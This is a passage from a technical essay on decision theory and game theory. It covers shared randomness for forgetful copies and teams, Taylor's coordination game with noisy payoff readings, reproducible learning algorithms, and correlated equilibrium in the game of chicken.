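An agent that updates on the coin would also carry out the plan. If a copy has seen heads and expects the other copy to follow the plan, it gets nothing by going to shop 2, so it goes to shop 1. Choosing from the prior matters earlier, when Alice decides to let the coin pick the shop.

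### Counting the copies as separate players

The game regains an equilibrium if each copy is treated as a separate player with Alice's payoffs. Both copies and Bob can each choose a shop by tossing a fair coin. Whichever shop a copy chooses, it meets the other copy with probability 1/2 and then expects 4.5, so its expected payoff is 2.25 at either shop. Bob is equally likely to find a meeting at either shop, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

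That equilibrium is poor, because Alice can guarantee 4 without any coins. In another equilibrium, both copies and Bob go to shop 1. Alice gets 4, and neither copy wants to leave, because it would miss the other copy and get nothing. In a third, Bob always goes to shop 1 and each copy goes there with probability 5/9, which gives Alice about 2.22. Swapping the shops in either of these two gives another equilibrium.

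Alice's copies stay at shop 1 with Bob only because each considers moving alone. Alice would gain 1 if both moved, and she can consider that option when she chooses a whole policy, so the equilibrium disappears. Choosing actions together let Dai's numbered copies win under UDT1.1, but here it prevents Alice and Bob from reaching a stable outcome.

In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) develop several equilibrium concepts that treat one forgetful player as several selves. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each type.

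Tewolde and colleagues compare causal and evidential reasoning. A causal self considers changing its action once, while an evidential self assumes that it would make the same change wherever it has the same information. A causal equilibrium always exists, in line with the result of Lambert and colleagues, but an evidential one may not. If Alice's copies are not numbered, they have the same information, so an evidential copy that considers going to shop 2 expects the other to go there too. The evidential equilibria are then the Nash equilibria, and this game has none. If the copies are numbered, they have different information, so each takes the other's choice as given, and equilibria exist again.

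Tewolde and colleagues use a football penalty as their version of Wichardt's game. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. She scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. A goal is worth 3 to her and any other outcome −1. If everyone randomises evenly, her expected payoff is 0. She could get 1 by always shooting to the same side against a goalkeeper who randomises evenly, but a goalkeeper who expected that would dive to that side.

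In a variant, the shooter cannot tell her two decisions apart, and a blocked shot to the left is worth λ to her instead of −1. An evidential equilibrium exists only if λ is at least 3. In that case the goalkeeper gains nothing by diving left, so the shooter can shoot left every time.

### Random numbers stored in advance

cousin_it's remedy is for an agent that expects to play such games to generate a long sequence of random numbers beforehand and keep it in memory. Its future copies will all have the sequence and can use it to choose the same shop, while Bob can only guess. cousin_it called such an agent "UDT1.2". He appealed to *reflective consistency*, the requirement that an agent should not want to change its own way of deciding. An agent that foresees the game would want its copies to share a source of randomness, so it should give them one.

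The agent must do this before the copying. Afterwards, each copy can only make draws of its own, and nothing links them.

The proposal may not need a new version of the theory. If the agent can act before it is copied, a UDT1.1 policy can prescribe storing random numbers, which both copies later observe. An agent whose prior gives enough probability to meeting somebody like Bob would then store the numbers under UDT1.1. If the agent had no chance to prepare, changing the rule would not be enough, because its copies would have no common random value to read.

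Tewolde and colleagues treat the same remedy as a change to the game. They note that the penalty game has an equilibrium if the shooter can draw a complete plan once and follow it at both decisions. By Kuhn's theorem, drawing once and drawing afresh at each decision are equivalent only for players who forget nothing. They exclude such plans because following one draw at both decisions would be a form of memory, and they want to study players who lack it. In cousin_it's proposal, the agent uses its memory, which the copies inherit.

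cousin_it had doubts about whether the idea belonged in the theory at all. Nobody had specified how UDT should behave against other players, so he thought the tweak might or might not be important enough for a version number. Under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he drew the boundary of decision theory around games in which all the players have one utility function. He did not expect anyone to reduce the rest of game theory to decision theory, which he compared to going back from Einstein to Newton. He was willing to go a little further and include games with different utility functions, provided that some group of players could together enforce the highest expected utility possible for them. Alice's copies fail this test too. The most they could ever get is 5, and even with a hidden coin they can enforce only 4.5.

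A reader of the coffee-shop post replied that a stored list might not be necessary. As a hobby, this reader had looked for ways to generate pseudo-random digits mentally from the date. The methods took about ten seconds to set up and at most about two seconds per digit, and any of them would be good enough for this game.

Using the date also avoids a problem with stored lists. If one copy has used three numbers since the copying and the other has used five, they will be at different places in the list. Copies that start from the date get the same digit as long as they agree on what day it is. But Bob knows the date too, so the digit is secret only if he doesn't know the method. If he had a copy of Alice's source code, he could do the same calculation.

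### Secrecy and reliability

A shared coin can fail Alice if Bob learns the result or if the copies read it differently.

Suppose the copies always read the same fair bit, and Bob guesses it correctly with probability a. Alice gets 4 when he is right and 5 when he is wrong, so her expected payoff is

4a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − a

Bob can achieve a = 1/2 without knowing anything, which leaves Alice with 4.5. If he sees the bit, she gets 4, the same as from a fixed choice. A leak can therefore remove the coin's entire benefit, but it cannot leave her worse off than if she had not used the coin.

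*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) shows that a random value does not help a team if its opponent can also see the value, because the team would do at least as well by always acting as if the most favourable result had come up. The reasoning is much the same as in the earlier proof about signals.

Misreading the coin is a more serious problem. Let c be the probability that the copies' bits agree, and suppose Bob can still only guess. When the bits differ, the copies miss each other and get nothing, so the policy is worth 4.5c. This is better than a fixed choice only if 4.5c is more than 4, which requires

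c > 8/9 ≈ 0.889

Two separate fair coins agree half the time, so c = 1/2, which gives the 2.25 found earlier. If the bits sometimes differ and Bob has some information about them, the coin is worth c(5 − a), which is more than 4 only if c exceeds 4/(5 − a).

| Chance that Bob guesses the bit | Value if the copies always agree | Agreement needed to beat a fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | above 0.889 |
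| 0.75 | 4.25 | above 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | above 0.976 |
| 1 | 4 | impossible |

Alice also needs a more reliable shared bit if she isn't sure that Bob is responding to her policy. Suppose she gives this probability b and otherwise expects him to toss a fair coin. A fixed choice is then worth 4.5 − 0.5b, and a hidden shared bit is better only if c is above 1 − b/9. If b is 0.1, the copies must agree about 99% of the time.

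These demands are high because Alice loses 5 when the copies miss each other but only 1 when Bob finds them. If she lost 4 when Bob found them, a fixed choice would guarantee 1, separate fair coins would guarantee 1.5, and a shared hidden coin would be worth 3c. The shared coin would be worth using whenever the copies' bits agreed more than half the time.

### Teams that agree on a plan beforehand

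Game theorists study the same problem as a contest between a team and an adversary. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) distinguishes three cases for a team of two. If the members can talk privately during the game, they effectively act as one player. If they cannot coordinate their random choices at all, each randomises separately, like Alice's copies with their own coins. In the intermediate case, they agree on tactics beforehand but cannot talk once the game starts, as in bridge or when poker players collude.

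Farina illustrates the intermediate case with envelopes. The members meet in secret and seal several joint plans in separate envelopes. Just before the game they pick one at random, and each member plays their part of the plan inside. They don't need to be together to pick, since they could both feed the time on a common clock into a random number generator and get the same envelope. As with the date, this works only if the adversary cannot reproduce the calculation.

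Brice and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which Ada and Bertrand play against an opponent called the Devil. All three say "heads" or "tails" at the same time. Ada and Bertrand win if all three say the same word, and otherwise the Devil wins. The Devil knows their strategy but not the results of their coin tosses.

If Ada and Bertrand always say the same word, the Devil says the other one and they never win. Suppose instead that they randomise separately, with Ada saying heads with probability x and Bertrand with probability y. They both say heads with probability xy and both say tails with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The Devil picks whichever word they are less likely to agree on, so they win with probability

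min{xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)}

Farina proves that this is never more than 1/4. Heads and tails play the same role, so assume that xy is the smaller of the two. Then x + y is at most 1, so xy is at most x(1 − x), which has a maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. Ada and Bertrand reach this value by each tossing a fair coin.

If they share a fair coin, they always agree and the Devil matches them half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. They can't guarantee more, because the Devil can choose his own word by tossing a fair coin. The shared coin doubles their chance of winning from 1/4, and it can help even if their readings of it sometimes differ. If the readings agree with probability c, they win with probability c/2, which is better than 1/4 whenever c is above 1/2.

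Farina also explains why joint planning restores the minimax theorem. A team with envelopes assigns a probability to each joint plan, and its expected payoff is the average of the plans' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. The payoff is therefore linear in the team's probabilities and also in the opponent's, as the theorem requires. With separate coins, the payoff contains products such as p², so it is not linear. Against a fair-coin Bob, "always shop 1" and "always shop 2" are each worth 4.5, but separate coins with p = 1/2 are worth only 2.25. An even mixture of the two joint plans is still worth 4.5.

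### Randomness that only some members share

A team may have several sources of randomness, each available to only some of its members. Brice and colleagues call the resulting games *dicey games*. Each source, or "die", gives a random number between 0 and 1 that the Devil never sees.

Suppose Ada and Bertrand have a third teammate, Claude, and all four players must say the same word for the team to win. The team's chance depends on who shares a die with whom:

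| Shared dice | Best chance the team can guarantee |
|---|---|
| None, only private dice | 1/8 |
| One for Ada and Bertrand, a private one for Claude | 1/4 |
| One for each pair | about 0.278 |
| One for all three | 1/2 |

The third row is the surprising one. Each player can see two dice, and no die is visible to all three. The team could ignore one of them and get 1/4 as in the second row. If each player says heads when the sum of their two dice is at most 1, the team also wins with probability 1/4. (Brice and colleagues give 1/6 for this strategy, but that figure leaves out some of the winning rolls.)

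The best strategy uses a threshold α of about 0.347. Each player says heads if both of their dice are above α, and otherwise says tails. All three say heads if all three dice are high, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say tails if everyone can see at least one low die. Since each player is missing a different die, this happens exactly when two or three of the dice are low, with probability

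3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 3α² − 2α³

The threshold makes the two probabilities equal at about 0.278, so the Devil does equally well with either word.

To prove that nothing does better, Brice and colleagues first show that the players need to know only whether each die roll is low or high. For any strategy, they pick two results of a die and have the players act as if one had come up when the roll is below a cut-off and the other when it is above. With the right pair of results and the right cut-off, neither all heads nor all tails becomes less likely. Doing this for each die leaves finitely many patterns of play, each with three cut-offs to choose, and they then use a computer solver to find the best value. In a general dicey game, the team needs to divide each die into at most as many intervals as the Devil has actions.

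More shared dice do not always help. With four players and a die for each pair, the best strategy uses only two of the six dice. The players split into two pairs, and each pair uses its die as a fair coin. The team wins with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 using private dice and 1/2 using one die shared by everybody. With five players, one pair uses its die as a coin and the other three players follow the threshold strategy, which wins with probability about 0.139. Brice and colleagues conjecture that larger teams should split up in the same way, and have checked this for up to seven players.

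Copies are in the best position when they all inherit the same stored list of random numbers from one original. An agent that prepares too late may do worse. Suppose it splits in two, and one of the copies then stores a list and splits again. Two of the resulting three copies share random numbers, and the third has only its own. These three copies could win against the Devil with probability 1/4.

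### How hard it is to find a stable policy

Wichardt's game is small enough that a few lines of algebra show it has no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues show that in larger games with forgetful players, even finding out whether an equilibrium exists is very hard.

Tewolde and colleagues' proof uses the penalty game as part of a larger game. The goalkeeper first chooses whether to leave with a payoff of 0 or to continue. If he continues, chance picks either the penalty game or some other game, Γ. He cannot continue in any equilibrium, because he and the shooter would then reach the penalty game with positive probability, and at least one of them would want to deviate. The whole game therefore has an equilibrium only if leaving is his best reply, which depends on how much the shooter can get in Γ. Deciding whether the whole game has an equilibrium would thus also answer a question about Γ,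 and they choose Γ so that this question is known to be hard.

For exact equilibria, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Equilibria may require irrational probabilities, so Tewolde and colleagues also consider the easier task of distinguishing games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an approximate one. This task is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. Roughly, an algorithm has to guess a set of policies and then check that no deviation improves on them, and the check is itself as hard as an NP problem. The result holds even for two players with opposed interests who never face the same information set twice in one run of the game.

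Alice could look for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff instead of an equilibrium. That policy always exists, but Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that approximating that payoff is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Causal equilibria, in which each self considers only its own move, are easier to find. They always exist, and finding an approximate one is about as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with many players. But they include outcomes such as the copies staying at shop 1 with Bob. Tewolde and colleagues show that these equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even when there is no opponent.

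A coin shared by the whole team simplifies the calculation. The payoff is linear in the probabilities of the joint plans, so the team can find its best mixture by *linear programming*, a standard method with fast algorithms. The coffee-shop game has only four joint plans, but the number can grow exponentially in a game with many moves. Farina therefore calls the problem "sometimes hard", compared with "very hard" for a team that cannot coordinate at all.

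Partial sharing does not make the problem as much easier. Brice and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether a team in a dicey game can guarantee a given payoff, using memory exponential in the size of the game's description. They also show that this problem is at least as hard as any that a guessing algorithm can solve in exponential time. If the number of dice each player can see is capped at a fixed limit, the problem becomes easier but is still at least as hard as solving systems of polynomial inequalities. That lower bound holds even for a team of two with one private die each and no shared dice.

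## Near-ties and uncertain payoffs

Alice's copies needed a hidden coin because Bob responded to their policy. A shared random number can also help players without an opponent, if they want a policy that does well whatever the payoffs turn out to be. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018), Jessica Taylor (jessicata) proved this for two players who share a utility function but see the payoffs with slightly different errors.

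In her game, each player chooses X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently, where u is between 0 and 2. The players can agree on a policy in advance but cannot talk once they have information about u.

If both players learn u exactly, they can choose Y when u is at least 1 and X otherwise, so they always get max(1, u), the larger of 1 and u. In Taylor's game, however, the players see u with a small error. Player 1 sees V₁ and player 2 sees V₂, each drawn independently and uniformly from between u − ε and u + ε.

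Let ε be 0.0001, and suppose each player chooses Y when their own reading is at least 1. If u is 0.5 or 1.5, both readings fall on the same side of 1 and the players match. If u is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the players choose differently half the time and their expected payoff is 0.5 instead of 1. The post's title refers to the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

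The errors do harm only because they are separate. If both players saw the same reading, they would always match, and they would lose at most 0.0001 by following the rule. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, distinguishes two kinds of outside help for a team. A "counsellor" knows what the members have observed and sends them all the same message, while a "coordinator" supplies random values that are independent of the environment. A counsellor who announced V₁ to both players would solve Taylor's game. She shows that a coordinator can come close to solving it too.

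### Why separate choices fail for some payoff

Moving the threshold only changes the value of u around which players choose differently. If they switch to Y at 1.2, they mismatch half the time when u is 1.2. They can avoid mismatches by always choosing X, but then they get 1 when they could have had 2.

Taylor proved that for any policy in which the players choose independently given their readings, even if they flip private coins, there is some u between 0 and 2 for which their expected payoff is at most max(1, u) − 0.5.

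The proof uses player 1's overall probability of choosing Y when the true value is u, written τ(u). This is the average of the player's probabilities over all readings between u − ε and u + ε. The policy may jump at a threshold, but the average cannot. If u rises by d, the range of readings gains a strip of width d at the top and loses one at the bottom, so τ changes by at most d/(2ε). With ε at 0.0001, for instance, raising u by 0.00001 changes the probability by at most 0.05. So τ is a continuous function of u, which leaves three cases:

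- If τ(0) is at least 1/2, let u be 0. Only matching on X pays anything, and player 1 chooses X at most half the time. The players expect at most 0.5, when they could have had 1.
- If τ(2) is at most 1/2, let u be 2. The players get at most 2 when player 1 chooses Y and at most 1 when player 1 chooses X. They expect at most 1.5, when they could have had 2.
- Otherwise τ starts below 1/2 and ends above it, so it equals 1/2 at some u in between. If player 2 chooses Y with probability q at that u, the players match with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. They expect at most half of max(1, u). Since max(1, u) is at least 1, they fall short of it by at least 0.5.

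The simple threshold at 1 does almost as well as this limit allows. When ε is 0.0001, its largest shortfall exceeds 0.5 by less than 10⁻⁸.

Better instruments, which make ε smaller, narrow the range of u in which the players are at risk, but the players still lose 0.5 somewhere in that range. Taylor notes that the proof relies only on continuity, so it also covers players who see u perfectly but whose probabilities change continuously with u.

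### A shared random threshold

Now let both players also see a random number R, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Define a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the reading v goes from 1 to 1.02:

f(v) = (v − 1) / 0.02

The function f is 0 for readings below 1, rises linearly to 1 at 1.02, and stays at 1 above that. Each player chooses Y if f of their own reading exceeds R, which is the same as choosing Y when the reading is above 1 + 0.02R. Both players therefore use the same threshold, which R sets somewhere between 1 and 1.02.

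If ε is 0.0001, the two readings differ by at most 0.0002, so the two values of f differ by at most 0.0002/0.02 = 0.01. The players choose differently only if R falls between those two values, which happens with probability at most 1%.

If u is at least 1.0201, both readings are at least 1.02 and both players choose Y. If u is at most 0.9999, both choose X. Neither case costs them anything. For u in between, the best possible payoff is at most 1.0201, and the players match at least 99% of the time, for at least 0.9999 each time. Their expected shortfall is therefore at most

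1.0201 − 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.03

This estimate is conservative because it combines the worst payoff for a match with the largest possible difference between the readings. The true maximum, averaged over the readings, is about 0.008.

| Policy, with ε = 0.0001 | Largest expected shortfall | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | u = 2 |
| Always Y | 1 | u = 0 |
| Y if the reading is at least 1 | 0.5 | u ≈ 1 |
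| Y if f(reading) exceeds a private random number | 0.51 | u ≈ 1.01 |
| Y if f(reading) exceeds the shared R | 0.008 | u ≈ 1.01 |

Taylor centred her own function on 1 and let it rise from 1 − √ε to 1 + √ε, which here means from 0.99 to 1.01. She showed that the expected payoff is then at least

max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε

so the players lose at most 0.0201. (Her proof counts every match as worth at least 1, which is slightly too generous when u is just below 1 and both choose Y, but the bound still holds.)

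The square root comes from a trade-off. If the threshold can fall anywhere in a range of width w around 1, the players mismatch with probability at most 2ε/w, so widening the range makes them more likely to agree. But the threshold may then be as far as w/2 from 1, and the players may agree on the worse action and lose up to about w/2. The sum 2ε/w + w/2 is smallest when w = 2√ε, where it equals 2√ε. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 cuts this bound on the loss by a factor of about 10.

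R doesn't need many digits. Six public coin tosses can pick one of 64 thresholds, about 0.0003 apart, between 1 and 1.02. For any u, at most one of these thresholds is within 0.0001, and at that threshold the players mismatch at most half the time, so their overall chance of a mismatch is below 1%.

Shared randomness also makes it easier to improve a policy in small steps. Suppose u is 1.5 and both players use separate coins to choose Y with the same probability p. Their expected payoff is 1.5p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 0.4, then rises to 1.5 at p = 1. Taylor described this as a valley of bad policies between decent and good ones, and expected it to make the best joint policy harder to reach through local improvements. If the players share one draw instead, their expected payoff is 1 + 0.5p, which increases steadily with p.

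### More players and more actions

Taylor extended the method to any finite game in which all players have the same utility function. Let n be the number of players, m the number of joint actions, and D the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Each player sees the payoff of every joint action with an error of at most ε. The errors can follow any pattern within that limit.

The players number the joint actions in advance. A player who reads the payoff of joint action j as vⱼ gives it the probability

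fⱼ(v) = exp(c · vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(c · vₖ)

This formula, called a *softmax*, gives higher probabilities to joint actions with higher payoffs, and more strongly so when the constant c is larger. Each player lays the m probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, finds the segment that contains R, and plays their part in the corresponding joint action.

Players with slightly different readings have slightly different segments. An error of ε changes each probability by a factor of at most exp(2cε), so each boundary between segments moves by at most exp(2cε) − 1. The probability that any player picks a different joint action from the one the true payoffs would give is at most n · m · (exp(2cε) − 1). The softmax has its own cost, because it sometimes picks an inferior joint action. Taylor showed that this costs at most m/(ec) on average, where e ≈ 2.718. Raising c reduces the cost of inferior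 picks but makes disagreement more likely. With c = 1/(2√(enεD)), the total loss is at most

4m√(nεD/e)

This bound on the loss goes to zero as the errors do, but it can be weak. For the original game, with two players, four joint actions, D at most 2 and ε at 0.0001, the bound is 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the rule designed for that game. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and if their payoffs range from 0 to 1, the bound is below 0.1 only when ε is under about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

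Part of the weakness comes from having many boundaries that can move. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, discuss a protocol that avoids this. Two players with different probability distributions each use shared randomness to draw one item, trying to match. If their probabilities for every event differ by at most δ, they draw different items with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ), however many items there are. For δ = 0.01, that is just under 2%. Bavarian and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee a lower probability in general.

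### The same problem in statistics

Two research teams that study separate samples from one population are in much the same position as Taylor's players. Each has a slightly different estimate of the true value, and they want their reported results to match.

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei et al., 2022) calls an algorithm reproducible if two runs on separate samples, using the same internal random bits, give exactly the same output with high probability. To estimate a proportion, its method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, uses the shared random bits to shift them all together, and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the sample estimate.

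Suppose the two teams' estimates differ by at most 0.002 and the intervals are 0.1 wide. If a fixed grid has a boundary at 0.5 and the true proportion is 0.5, the estimates will often fall on opposite sides of that boundary. With a random shift, a boundary falls between the estimates with probability at most 0.002/0.1, or 2%. The shift serves the same purpose as the random threshold in Taylor's game.

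Hopkins and Moran (2025) explain in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that without shared random bits, no algorithm for a non-trivial statistical task can guarantee matching outputs with a probability above 1/2. By their bound, if an algorithm without random bits can reach that limit, eight shared bits are enough to reduce the chance of a mismatch to 1%.

In *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) studied algorithms that learn to sort cases into two classes. They proved that two runs of such an algorithm need at least one shared random bit even if they only have to classify most cases alike. Their proof uses the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, a many-dimensional version of the step in which Taylor's τ has to pass through 1/2.

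Agreement also takes more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that limiting the chance of a mismatch to ρ multiplies the sample size by roughly 1/ρ², so cutting that chance from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many observations. In Taylor's game, the chance of a mismatch is proportional to the error in the readings for a given range of thresholds, and the error of a statistical estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

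### A prior makes the random number unnecessary

These results guarantee agreement for every possible population, and Taylor's second result guarantees that the loss is small for every u. An updateless agent wants the policy with the highest average payoff under its prior, so it doesn't need guarantees that hold in every case.

Taylor pointed out that players who have a prior over u need no randomness, shared or private. Some fixed threshold does at least as well as R, by the earlier proof about signals that carry no information. Meshram gives a similar proof for engineering teams that know the distribution of their environment.

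Suppose the prior spreads u evenly between 0 and 2. With a fixed threshold at 1, the players risk choosing different actions only when u is within 0.0001 of 1, which has probability 0.0001. Their expected loss is about 0.00003. If they instead use R to choose a threshold between 1 and 1.02, their expected loss is about 0.00007, because they sometimes agree on the worse action.

Other priors make ties more likely. If the prior probability that u is exactly 1 is 0.1, a threshold at 1 loses 0.05 on average. The players can avoid nearly all of this loss by moving the threshold to 1.01.

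For any prior over u, some fixed threshold works well on average, although none works well for every u. Each of the hundred thresholds 1.0001, 1.0003 and so on up to 1.0199 is risky only when u is within 0.0001 of it. These ranges do not overlap, so under any prior, at least one has a probability of 1% or less. Players who use the threshold in that range lose less than 0.03 on average.

Both players must use the same threshold for switching to Y. If one switches when u reaches 1 and the other when it reaches 1.01, they are certain to mismatch when u is 1.005. They can agree on the threshold in advance, or do the same calculation from the same prior.

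Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that randomness is never really needed. According to a summary of his argument that MinibearRex reposts in *seq rerun worse than random*, if adding randomness improves a system, the system must have been doing worse than random, and anyone who recognises this should be able to build a better system without randomness. In Taylor's game, this holds for players with a prior, who can see which threshold to avoid. Players without a prior know that every threshold has a weak point but not which weak points matter.

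*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* raises a similar puzzle about combining forecasts from several experts. Choosing an answer at random, with probability proportional to the weight of the experts who back it, has a better proven upper bound on expected error than always choosing the answer with the most weight. The puzzle is how this noise could help, since it sometimes leads to choosing the answer judged less likely. The better bound doesn't imply a lower average error under any particular prior, because a bound that holds for every sequence of events describes the worst one.

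Icard (2019) points out in *Why Be Random?* that the Bayesian case against randomising assumes that the agent's choice has no effect on the state of the world. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors if the opponent learns the agent's strategy before moving. Icard also argues that, even without an opponent, a random device can help an otherwise ideal agent whose memory is limited, as a coin helped the absent-minded driver.

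### When nobody can write down the prior

Commenters on Taylor's post debated what she had shown. A reader called gjm thought that randomness as such mattered little. In gjm's view, R helps because the players share it and a hypothetical adversary cannot see it, and anything else with those two properties would help too. If no adversary sets u, the players should care about their average payoff, and they don't need R. If they fear the worst case in everything, that includes the worst value of R, so R doesn't help. R helps only players who prepare for the worst u while averaging over R.

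Taylor agreed with most of this, but said that people can have reasons to care about the worst case even when nobody is trying to hurt them.

Another reader, Dagon, asked why the players couldn't just agree on R = 0.5. In the worked example, that would fix the threshold at 1.01, and the players would lose about half their payoff if u were 1.01. Dagon objected that every value of R fails for some u. That is true, but for any given u, only about 1% of the values of R put the players at risk. Taylor's guarantee holds u fixed and averages over R. Rohin Shah added that the post never specifies a distribution for u, so the players can average only over R.

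Taylor compared her method with *quicksort*, which sorts a list by picking one element, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating this on each part. Always picking the first element makes it slow on some lists, including those already in order, while picking at random gives a good expected running time on every list. A version designed around an accurate prior over lists would do better still, but the random version is simpler, easier to prove things about, and handles unexpected lists.

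Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended guarantees on similar grounds. A Bayesian might prefer to prove that an algorithm works well on average under the agents' prior, and randomness never helps with that. But specifying the true prior is usually far too hard. Christiano imagined a "slightly more wise Bayesian" who wants an algorithm that works well under the real prior without being able to look that prior up, and who therefore needs randomness again.

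In Taylor's game, Christiano's Bayesian knows that some threshold is safe but can't work out which. Averaging over the candidates for the real prior would give a single prior with a safe threshold of its own, but Christiano's complaint is that the players can't do that calculation. His argument is therefore a good reason for a designer or a limited agent to use R, but it doesn't apply to an idealised updateless agent, which has its prior and can evaluate every policy.

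Wei Dai's reply does apply to the ideal agent. He suggested that a Bayesian's prior may give significant weight to an environment containing something that runs through the agent's decision algorithm and returns the worst input for it. The agent would then have a reason to randomise without giving up expected utility.

The weight matters because R can be pointless if the players are certain that they face an adversary. Taylor's guarantee concerns *regret*, the shortfall from max(1, u). If the adversary instead wants the players' payoff to be low, always choosing X secures 1 whatever u is, and no policy can secure more. R becomes valuable when the players aren't sure that they face an adversary.

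Suppose the prior gives probability 0.1 to an adversary who knows the policy but not R and sets u to minimize the payoff. Otherwise, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

| Policy | No adversary | Adversary | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y if the reading is at least 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.175 |
| Y if f(reading) exceeds the shared R | 1.25 | 0.997 | 1.225 |

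An updateless agent with this prior uses R, because doing so has the highest expected utility of the three. Using R is better than the threshold at 1 as long as the probability of an adversary is above about 1 in 15,000.

### Why R must be independent of the payoff

The guarantee fails if u can depend on R. Suppose the adversary learns that R is 0.25. The threshold is then 1.005, so the adversary sets u to 1.005, and the players mismatch half the time. If the adversary learns R with probability 0.1 and aims to maximise regret, the players' expected shortfall rises from about 0.008 to about 0.06.

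Taylor described R as chosen after u, which rules out this kind of dependence. Dagon answered that only what the adversary knows matters, not the order. A number drawn a year in advance gives the same guarantee as one drawn at the last moment, provided that nothing that determines u depends on it.

R and u can also be related by accident. Suppose the players take R from the last digits of a market price, and u happens to equal 1 plus 0.02 times those digits. Then u always falls exactly on their threshold, and they mismatch half the time.

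An updateless agent that knew of this connection would treat the digits as information about u. It would see that u is never below 1, so it would always choose Y. The agent therefore needs a joint prior over u and R, including how u might depend on its policy.

The players do not have to read R perfectly. If their readings differ by 0.01, their thresholds differ by 0.0002, which adds at most one percentage point to the chance of a mismatch. Alice's copies could tolerate less error, because a wrong reading of their single bit always sent them to different shops.

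## Signals when interests differ: correlated equilibrium

Taylor's players share a utility function, so once they have a good rule for using R, neither has a reason to break it. Players with different utility functions may be tempted to break a rule, and they may want different rules. A *correlated equilibrium* is an arrangement that such players would keep. Robert Aumann developed the idea in 1974, and Forges and Ray trace the name to a paper by Rosenthal from the same year.

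### Chicken with private recommendations

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must yield or dare. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff first.

| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. Yielding is then worth 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and daring is worth the same, 7 × 2/3. Both drivers dare, and so crash, with probability 1/9.

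A public coin could pick who yields. Both drivers would follow it, because daring against a driver who dares earns 0 instead of 2, and yielding to a driver who yields earns 6 instead of 7. Each expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, which is slightly worse than randomising separately. The coin prevents crashes, but it also stops the drivers from both yielding, which has the highest total payoff.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a better arrangement. A device picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. If both obey, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Obeying is the better choice after either recommendation:

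| A driver hears | The other driver heard | Yielding is worth | Daring is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yield" | "Yield" or "dare", equally likely | 4 | 3.5 |
| "Dare" | "Yield" | 6 | 7 |

The arrangement works only because each driver's recommendation is private. If a driver told to yield knew that the other had also been told to yield, they would dare instead, to get 7 rather than 6.

### What a correlated equilibrium requires

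Let P(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends action a to player 1 and b to player 2. The device gives a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b P(a, b) · [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0

and the matching condition holds for player 2. The sum is what player 1 gains on average by obeying the recommendation a instead of switching to a′, provided that player 2 obeys.

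Suppose a device for chicken assigns probability y to both drivers yielding, x to each outcome in which only one yields, and c to the crash. A driver told to yield has no incentive to disobey if 2x − y ≥ 0, and a driver told to dare has none if x − 2c ≥ 0. The best device under both conditions has y = 1/2, x = 1/4 and c = 0. Each driver's expected payoff is 5.25, slightly more than in Aumann's example, but a driver told to yield is then indifferent about obeying. Aumann notes that correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because the conditions are linear in the probabilities.

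A purely public signal can achieve only averages of Nash equilibria. Once both players have seen the signal value h, each knows how the other will act, or with what probabilities. Neither wants to depart from the rule only if their strategies at h form a Nash equilibrium. If vₕ is the pair of payoffs in that equilibrium, the players expect

Σₕ ρ(h) · vₕ

The three Nash equilibria of chicken have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 28/3 (about 9.33). The two drivers therefore cannot get a total of more than 28/3 with a public signal, but they get 10 with Aumann's private recommendations.

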